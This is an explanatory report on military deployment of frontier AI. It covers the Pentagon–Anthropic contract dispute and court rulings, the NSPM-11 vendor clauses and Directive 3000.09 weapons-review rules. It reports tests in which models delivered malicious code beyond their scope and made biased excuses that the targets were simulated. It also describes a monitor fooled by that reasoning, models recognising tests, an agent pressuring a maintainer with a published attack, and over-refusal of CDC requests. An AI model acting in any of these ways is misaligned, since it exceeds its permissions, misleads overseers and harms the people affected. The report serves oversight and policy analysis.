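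The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer, such as treating signs that he used AI tools as evidence that he was an AI. All of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that he was simulated, whereas honest mistakes should fall on both sides. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than any other model, including some less capable ones, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think it was probably biased towards finishing the task, though they cannot confirm this without details of its training. Written reasoning reduced legal violations in Li and colleagues' tests, but here it seems to have helped the model make excuses.

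### What changed in newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each with a clearly stated target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else. They also recorded the main reason each model gave when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
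| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the trend in September. However, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it thinks the consequences are real.

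The improvement in Anthropic's models is also uncertain. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer Claude models have better values or are better at recognising a test.

In Anthropic's own replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI measured 1% or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's test included a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted area, which may explain much of the gap. The rates therefore depend on how strongly a test tempts the model as well as on the model itself, and nobody knows how strongly a war would tempt it. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but more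 alignment training reduced it.

There is little evidence so far that models have secret aims of their own. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case. That is mildly reassuring, though a model that recognised the test could have behaved well only to pass it. Bad conduct has also occurred outside tests. Anthropic cites an autonomous agent that published an article personally attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code, in an attempt to make him reverse the decision.

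### Monitors that believe the model

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. The monitors that block harmful actions as they happen worked reliably. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards failed to flag Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. A military that kept full records of a model's reasoning could make the same mistake if its reviewers, human or AI, took the explanations at face value.

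The reasons for holding back listed in the table support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that it might behave worse where attacking is easier. A runtime monitor on drone orders would be one such obstacle, and it would check the orders regardless of the model's reasons for giving them.

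## The Pentagon's contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records of test runs. It could not do the same on the Pentagon's classified networks, because it cannot see what anyone there asks Claude to do. In early 2026, the company and the Pentagon began a dispute over how much control a supplier should keep over its model once the military is running it. The lawsuits that followed are the best public evidence of who can limit, inspect or switch off a model on those networks.

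### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in work ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of the tools the military now runs on its classified networks. The released documents include a contract for OpenAI's classified deployment, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

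One clause in the OpenAI papers calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that turns down as few requests as possible. Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause reached the final contract. OpenAI says that the department proposed it in a draft and removed it when the company objected. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document containing the clause was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The clause is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but poor evidence that it got one.

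### Two uses Anthropic would not permit

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

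In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

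The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that his order to contractors had no basis in statute. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close here". Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

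### The reasons on each side

The Pentagon's central argument is about who is accountable for a war. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" when officials accountable to the public should set the terms. Michael also made a practical argument, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identify as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, he had a real grievance,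 because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to answer a call.

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic concedes in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

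The two arguments don't fully address each other. Someone could believe that Claude is too unreliable to fire weapons and still think the Pentagon should make that judgement, which may be what Hegseth meant by "understandable". Anthropic's best reply is that the developer knows most about how its model fails. That is a reason to listen to Anthropic, but it doesn't obviously justify giving the company the final decision.

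### What Anthropic could see and change

The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off mid-operation did not hold up in the California case. The table draws on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. He has an obvious interest, but the government offered no evidence to contradict him and itself relied on part of his account.

| Action | Anthropic | Pentagon and its contractors |
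|---|---|---|
| Read what users ask | Cannot | Presumably can |
| Forbid a use | Only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcing it | Decide in practice what users do |
| Read the monitor's risk scores | Cannot | Presumably can |
| Test a new version | Answers questions and responds to feedback | Test it, with the cloud provider, before approving it |
| Change the model | Can only train a replacement | Decide whether and when to install the replacement |
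| Switch the model off | Cannot | Can |

Anthropic's two prohibitions were therefore only contractual. If an officer had broken one, the company would probably have learned about it from the news. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything, and it is unclear whether anyone at the Pentagon reads the scores. They would matter more than the contract against a misaligned model, because a usage policy does not bind the model.

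An installed Claude model also stays the same until somebody replaces it, so Anthropic could not secretly update it during a war. But if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault, it could only warn the Pentagon and hope that someone acted.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Lin paused one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. The statute behind it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reason to think that Anthropic would. She also ruled that the government had punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair hearing. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

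The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review it. In April the court declined to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

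The 2018 law also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also describes the dissent, in which Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that any replacement supplier would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

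The two laws define the risk differently, so both rulings can stand, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny: *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

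The "amber" argument is a good one, and it applies to every supplier, because militaries will want newer models and buyers can't inspect how they are trained. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers told Lin that models are so "enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The Pentagon used this general concern about language models against one company while moving the same work to that company's competitors.

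Lin was less worried because the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and nobody had given her evidence that the tests would miss a flaw that Anthropic had introduced. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, newer Claude models often suspected they were being tested. If a model suspects a test, passing it is weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim, whether a saboteur planted the aim or training produced it by accident.

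A supplier can also build in limits that users don't know about. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" in June. Fable 5 was a commercial model and Anthropic backed down, but the episode makes the judges' concern seem more plausible than it did in Lin's courtroom.

### What the replacements agreed to

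On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. According to Vincent, he said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael had a strong incentive to say this, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison.

Much less is public about the terms the new suppliers accepted. Hegseth's January order covered all AI contracts, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Yet according to the OpenAI researcher who welcomed it, OpenAI's contract, announced hours after the break with Anthropic, bars the use of its models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted this limit from OpenAI just after refusing it from Anthropic.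 OpenAI's clause may only repeat limits already in law and Pentagon policy, in which case it places no new restriction on the military.

OpenAI and the Pentagon also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though OpenAI was a rival that had just won Anthropic's business. Whether he was right depends largely on where the layer runs. If OpenAI runs the software on its own servers, it could block a request and alert the company. If the Pentagon controls the software, OpenAI would be able to see about as little as Anthropic could with Claude Gov's monitor. It is unclear which arrangement the contract provides, and whether Google or xAI can monitor military use at all. Henderson's warning suggests that a supplier able to block requests would think hard before doing so.

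### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

President Trump settled part of the argument on 5 June with a memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. The wording is unclear about whether a supplier could do any of this with permission, but a summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) suggests that it could with prior approval. The memorandum also orders a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

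Agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year. Breaking Defense pointed out that this allowed the National Security Agency to keep using Claude Mythos. The policy will probably appear as terms in companies' contracts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

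The clause sensibly targets the capability regardless of motive, since a remote off switch is as useful to a thief as to its owner. But it does not settle whether a company is "preventing use" when its model refuses a request. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that the clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides which uses are lawful.

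The clause names companies and adversaries but not misaligned models. The memorandum does require systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That is close to what a defence against a misaligned model needs. With suppliers excluded, however, the agencies must do the monitoring themselves, and they need people who can recognise from a model's records that it is going wrong. The memorandum orders more hiring, training and standard test methods, which may help in time.

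### What a refusal can stop

Refusals mainly guard against misuse, since a model with aims of its own would not refuse to pursue them. If a commander ordered a strike on a village and the model declined to draft the task, someone would have to write it by hand, and the delay and the record might both matter.

Refusals can also cause harm when the model is wrong to refuse. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had ordinary reasons to ask about disease. Anthropic fixed the problem with its partners, but there would be no time for a fix in an air-defence system that has to stop a missile in the next twenty seconds.

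When the concern is loss of control, though, an open refusal is one of the safer things a model can do. It withholds help and cannot point a weapon at anything. It is also visible, unlike silently leaving a launcher off a list. A misaligned model could hamper a campaign by feigning scruples, but officers would notice the refusals and could switch to another model.

Asking for "minimal refusal rates" might therefore reduce the objections that officers can see without making the model more likely to do what they meant. It would also weaken a safeguard where one model passes work to another. If a misaligned planning model prompted another company's model to write an order for a strike on a school, the second model's refusal could be the only warning.

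### Supplier access as a way in

Unlike the Pentagon, a supplier that can read the records of its model's work knows the model's history and can recognise faults it has already seen with other customers. But the records would also show which targets the military was considering and what the military didn't know, which would make the supplier very attractive to foreign spies.

The power to change the model is far more dangerous than the power to read, and it worried the Pentagon's lawyers in March. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes their warning that AI systems are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", meaning manipulation by Anthropic itself. A spy, an angry employee or a misaligned model operating inside the supplier could alter every copy at once if they controlled a live update channel. A planted fault could reach many units on the same day,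 which brings the danger much closer to the scale of a catastrophe. NSPM-11 closes this route if agencies enforce it, which is a real gain in safety regardless of the merits of the dispute that produced it.

The Pentagon could give suppliers partial access. Supplier staff with security clearances could read the records in a government building, on machines that can't alter the model. The supplier could send new versions as files for the government to test and install, much as Ramasamy says already happens. The government would control the off switch, and the supplier could tell the government when to use it. The vendor clause doesn't forbid this, since it concerns disabling and modifying, not reading.

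If Anthropic had found a hidden aim in Claude Gov in April and urged the Pentagon to shut it down, officials who had just called the company hostile in court might well have distrusted the warning and taken it for a manoeuvre in the dispute.

### One model or several

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any one company's model may fall behind. NSPM-11 orders agencies to bring in the best models from several vendors. Whether this makes a misaligned model less dangerous depends on how the models are connected.

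Using several models raises the risk that one with a dangerous aim will influence a strike if each can do so alone, but lowers it if the models must check each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each model independently has a 1% chance of having a dangerous aim. If the military uses three models and each can influence a strike without the others, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 3%. If every strike needs two particular models to agree, the chance that both are dangerous is 0.01%.

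Michael described using the models side by side. He said that they have "different attributes depending on the mission", which suggests that users choose one for each job. Cross-checking costs more and takes longer, and users who like Grok for its speed won't like waiting for a second model to check its output.

The gain from cross-checking would also be smaller than the arithmetic implies, because the models are not independent. Companies train them on overlapping material with similar methods. Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra come from rival companies, yet both often tried to deliver malicious code in the UK institute's simulations. Two models that both tend to finish a task whatever the consequences might agree on the same bad strike.

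Having several models makes it easier to drop one. In September, more than six months after Trump's order, the Pentagon was still moving the last tenth of its classified work off Claude. That pace was tolerable for a contract dispute, but if officials learned that a model was working against them, they would want it removed the same day. They would hesitate much less if another model were already installed and the staff had practised the switch.

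## Directive 3000.09 and legal reviews of weapons

With suppliers losing influence, the Pentagon's own rules are the main limit on what AI may do in American weapons, and the most important of these is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A revised version took effect on 25 January 2023.

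### Which version is in force

NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version or said whether it had finished one. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date, so some of the new rules may never become public. The only text outsiders can check is still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

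An update could make the rules stricter or looser. The White House told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to adopt only AI they can control. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' judgement over the use of force. He had no reply about a week later, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy would be out of date within six months.

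### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons at every stage from design to combat. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any system that is not a weapon system. It takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines one roughly as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to work.

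An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is supposed to engage only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and home in on its own.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls it unclear whether "any armored vehicle" would be specific enough. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a general class or model of tank does not, which seems to settle the question. A commander who lets drones destroy any missile launcher in a valley for two hours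 is therefore using them as autonomous weapons, even though a person has set the place, the time and the type of target.

In Just Security's other, harder example, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the software has to decide which tanks those are, which is close to selecting targets.

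The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it doesn't define. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. Some other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from an operator. Its controls must show its status and give clear steps for switching functions on and off.

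Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." That may be true in practice, but the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons with nobody in the loop. Just Security found no report that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon of that kind, and no Pentagon statement ruling it out.

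The directive requires weapons to use "appropriate" technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain. That would be very hard for a frontier model to satisfy. In the Anthropic case, the government's lawyers called such models "enormous and opaque". A strict reading of the requirement would keep frontier models out of weapons altogether, but the word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon room to read it more loosely.

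### Who has to approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that it has been tested under realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

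Formal development begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design, and "fielding" doesn't include tests, exercises or experiments. Prototypes like those in the Pentagon's drone-swarm competition can therefore probably fly without the approvals required before formal development and fielding.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment;
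- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again with a supervisor and only against equipment;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

The Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption had made it easier to develop a robot dog with a cannon. Unlike the exemption for bases, it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. A service could perhaps argue that a drone that destroyed a launcher was defending the scout drone overhead. Most lawyers would probably call that a stretch, but the text has no limit on distance or time that rules it out.

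Each service decides whether its own weapon needs the review, and a working group of officials advises services that ask. Senior officials therefore see only the weapons that a service sends them. The public sees even less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

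In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration.

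### When the software changes

An approved autonomous weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive doesn't define how much an algorithm has to change to require new approval. Engineers can list the changes to hand-written software, but when a new language model replaces an old one, every parameter may change while scores on the Pentagon's tests barely move. The military service could reasonably call the replacement either a new algorithm or the same capability with better performance, and it has a strong incentive to choose the second if it wants a newer model every few months.

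Smaller changes to a weapon already in service still require testing. Testers have to check that critical safety features still work and identify any new "operating states", the conditions the weapon can be in. This method suits a missile with a dozen modes, but a model that accepts any sentence has too many possible inputs for testers to list its states, so they can only sample its behaviour.

The directive also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest it comes to addressing misalignment. Its examples of what can cause a failure include coding errors, jamming and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, but not a system that pursues an aim of its own, although its definition of failure is broad enough to cover one. Such a system would be hard to detect because the analysis relies on tests, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

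Any AI inside a weapon must also comply with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy. The office that oversees the strategy had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, which covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Officials also acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which covers the same report.

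### Five AI components under the 2023 text

The directive sorts weapons by what they do, so how it applies to a frontier model depends on where the model runs and what it controls.

| Component | Does the directive apply? | What decides it | Senior approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ranks targets for an officer | Probably not, if it runs apart from any weapon | Exclusion of systems that are not weapon systems | No |
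| Model that turns speech into drone orders | Yes, if the drones are armed | Exclusion of unarmed vehicles; definition of a specific target group | Only if the drones may choose targets from a class |
| Model that plans missions aboard an armed drone | Yes | Definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, if the model is to select targets and no exemption fits |
| Fire-control code written by AI | Yes, as part of the weapon | Testing requirements | Only if the weapon needs them anyway |
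| Cyber agent | No | Exclusion of cyber capabilities | No |

How Directive 3000.09 treats software that ranks targets depends on where the software runs. In the control station of an armed drone, a program that points out possible targets fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon almost word for word. In a headquarters, on a platform like Maven, the same program looks like a planning tool. Someone could argue that Maven is part of the weapon systems it sends orders to, since the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system. If that argument succeeded, the requirements for testing and clear controls would apply, but the senior approvals would not, because an officer still selects the targets. The directive sets no minimum for how long the officer looks at a target or how much evidence the officer sees.

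**Turning speech into orders.** A model that translates speech into orders for armed drones is probably part of their controls, which must make clear what the operator does and what the machine does. In the earlier example, the commander ordered an attack on missile launchers, a type of target, so the drones would be acting as autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had approved them only as semi-autonomous, the order would break the directive. If the commander instead picked out one launcher on the map and the model wrote "any launcher" in the task, one wrong field would make the drones attack in the same forbidden way. But the categories depend partly on what people intend, so the weapon would arguably still be semi-autonomous and the mistake would count as a failure. Nobody would have to seek senior approval beforehand, and testing would have to catch the error.

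**Planning aboard an armed drone.** When an operator has chosen the target, the onboard model may work out the route and timing. If the model chooses the target itself, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Drones that can choose their own targets but whose operators don't let them are harder to classify. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. A weapon is exempt from senior review if nobody intends it to work autonomously in any mode, so a service can avoid the review through its operating procedures. That is reasonable if the worry is a careless crew, since crews usually follow procedures, but procedures restrain a misaligned model only if a separate device or program enforces them.

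The directive's rules for fire-control code are the same whether a human or an AI writes it. The weapon's software must pass testing and meet the system-safety standard that the services already use. The responsible-AI rules cover AI "capabilities" in a weapon, and ordinary code arguably isn't one, even if a model wrote it. Rewriting the code also wouldn't count as a substantially different algorithm if the weapon behaved the same in tests. The rules specific to AI-written code are in the software instruction, which the Pentagon's chief information officer signed on 31 August, according to Harper.

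The directive's clearest exclusion is for systems operating in cyberspace, the kind of work in which frontier models have most plainly exceeded their limits. A US cyber agent that took over an enemy drone and flew it into a barracks would cause the same harm as a missile, yet the directive wouldn't govern the agent. The directive would govern an American weapon that the agent reached by accident, because it requires weapons to be able to resist interference by "unauthorized parties". The agent would still be subject to other policies on military cyber operations, many of them classified.

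### What a legal review examines

Military lawyers also review new weapons, including those that do not need the senior approvals. For most countries, this obligation comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Its military has reviewed weapons under its own rules since 1974, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

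The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* sets out three main questions for legal reviews of weapons. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury? Is it inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can use it in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians? Does a treaty or other rule ban weapons of its type? Reviewers also consider whether the weapon needs specific restrictions. An autonomous drone that mistakes farm trucks for launchers might be lawful to use at sea but not near a village.

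These questions are about the weapon's ordinary effects, but most disputes about AI concern how it performs. A lawyer reviewing an autonomous drone needs to know how often it misidentifies targets in fog, near civilians or when an enemy tries to fool it, and has to rely on engineers for the numbers. The review can't be better than the engineers' tests, and if a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, the lawyer would have no independent way to find out.

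### Whether a ranking program or an update needs one

U.S. legal reviews cover weapons, so a program that only advises an officer would usually not get one. If it did, it would pass easily, because a ranked list of targets injures nobody by itself and no treaty bans it. A bad ranking could contribute to many unlawful strikes, but the reviewer would probably attribute them to how people used the list.

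Article 36 is worded more broadly, because a "means or method of warfare" can include the way a military fights as well as its weapons. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued on this basis that states should review AI decision-support systems too. An obvious objection is that maps, binoculars and databases also influence attacks, and nobody reviews them as weapons. Another is that lawyers already check individual strikes, so a faulty recommendation should get a legal check before anyone acts on it.

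That answer works for a single bad recommendation. It is less convincing when one model advises on thousands of strikes, because each lawyer sees only a few and can't tell that the model keeps moving the same kind of target up the list. A review of the program before use would at least give someone the job of looking for such patterns. But the reviewers would have to ask different questions, such as how often the model omits evidence of civilians and whether its errors favour one kind of target.

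In 2011 the US Air Force set a precedent for extending legal reviews to software when it began requiring them for cyber capabilities as well as weapons. A cyber agent could therefore need a legal review even though it isn't part of a munition and Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to these reviews, advises a new review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function. Replacing the model that selects targets aboard a drone would probably qualify. Replacing a model that drafts routes might not, unless the new one can do more. The Pentagon's requirement to review modifications has a similar effect, but neither source sets a threshold for software that changes every few months. If the original program was never reviewed, as may be true of the language models in Maven, an update has no earlier review to reopen.

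### How the UK and others handle it

The United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre review weapons at several stages of procurement, so they can raise problems before the design is final. They also consider how the law may develop during a weapon's service life. Most parties to the Protocol are less systematic, and researchers have usually found formal review procedures in no more than about twenty states.

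Countries also differ on how much control a person should keep. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, lists several standards. British defence policy has required "appropriate human oversight" of AI since November 2024, while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to UN talks on autonomous weapons.

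These phrases may influence a legal reviewer, but none settles whether software that recommends targets is a weapon. A British lawyer reviewing a system like Maven would have an easier starting point than an American one, because Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. It is unclear from the Ministry of Defence's public policy whether it interprets Article 36 that broadly for AI advisers.

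### The bills in Congress

CFR observes that NSPM-11 leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command, not outside regulators. Congress is therefore the main outside body that could tighten the rules, and the proposal furthest along is the Senate's version of the annual defence authorization bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting the legislation on 10 June. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted its AI provisions, which largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee also used large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced other bills.

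The draft would write the directive's review process into law, along with criteria for testing. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also bar any AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The draft's most relevant provision for software like Maven would, according to NOTUS, forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's standard from weapons to attack planning. But NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgment involves. An officer who approved a target list after a glance could claim to have met the standard.

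The record-keeping rule could do more against a misaligned adviser, because investigators could search a whole campaign's records for a consistent bias. It would help only if it covered planning tools as well as weapons and the records included what the software left out.

The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these systems work against a realistic enemy, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Testing frontier models requires people who know both weapons and AI, and the office is unlikely to hire many of them after such a cut.

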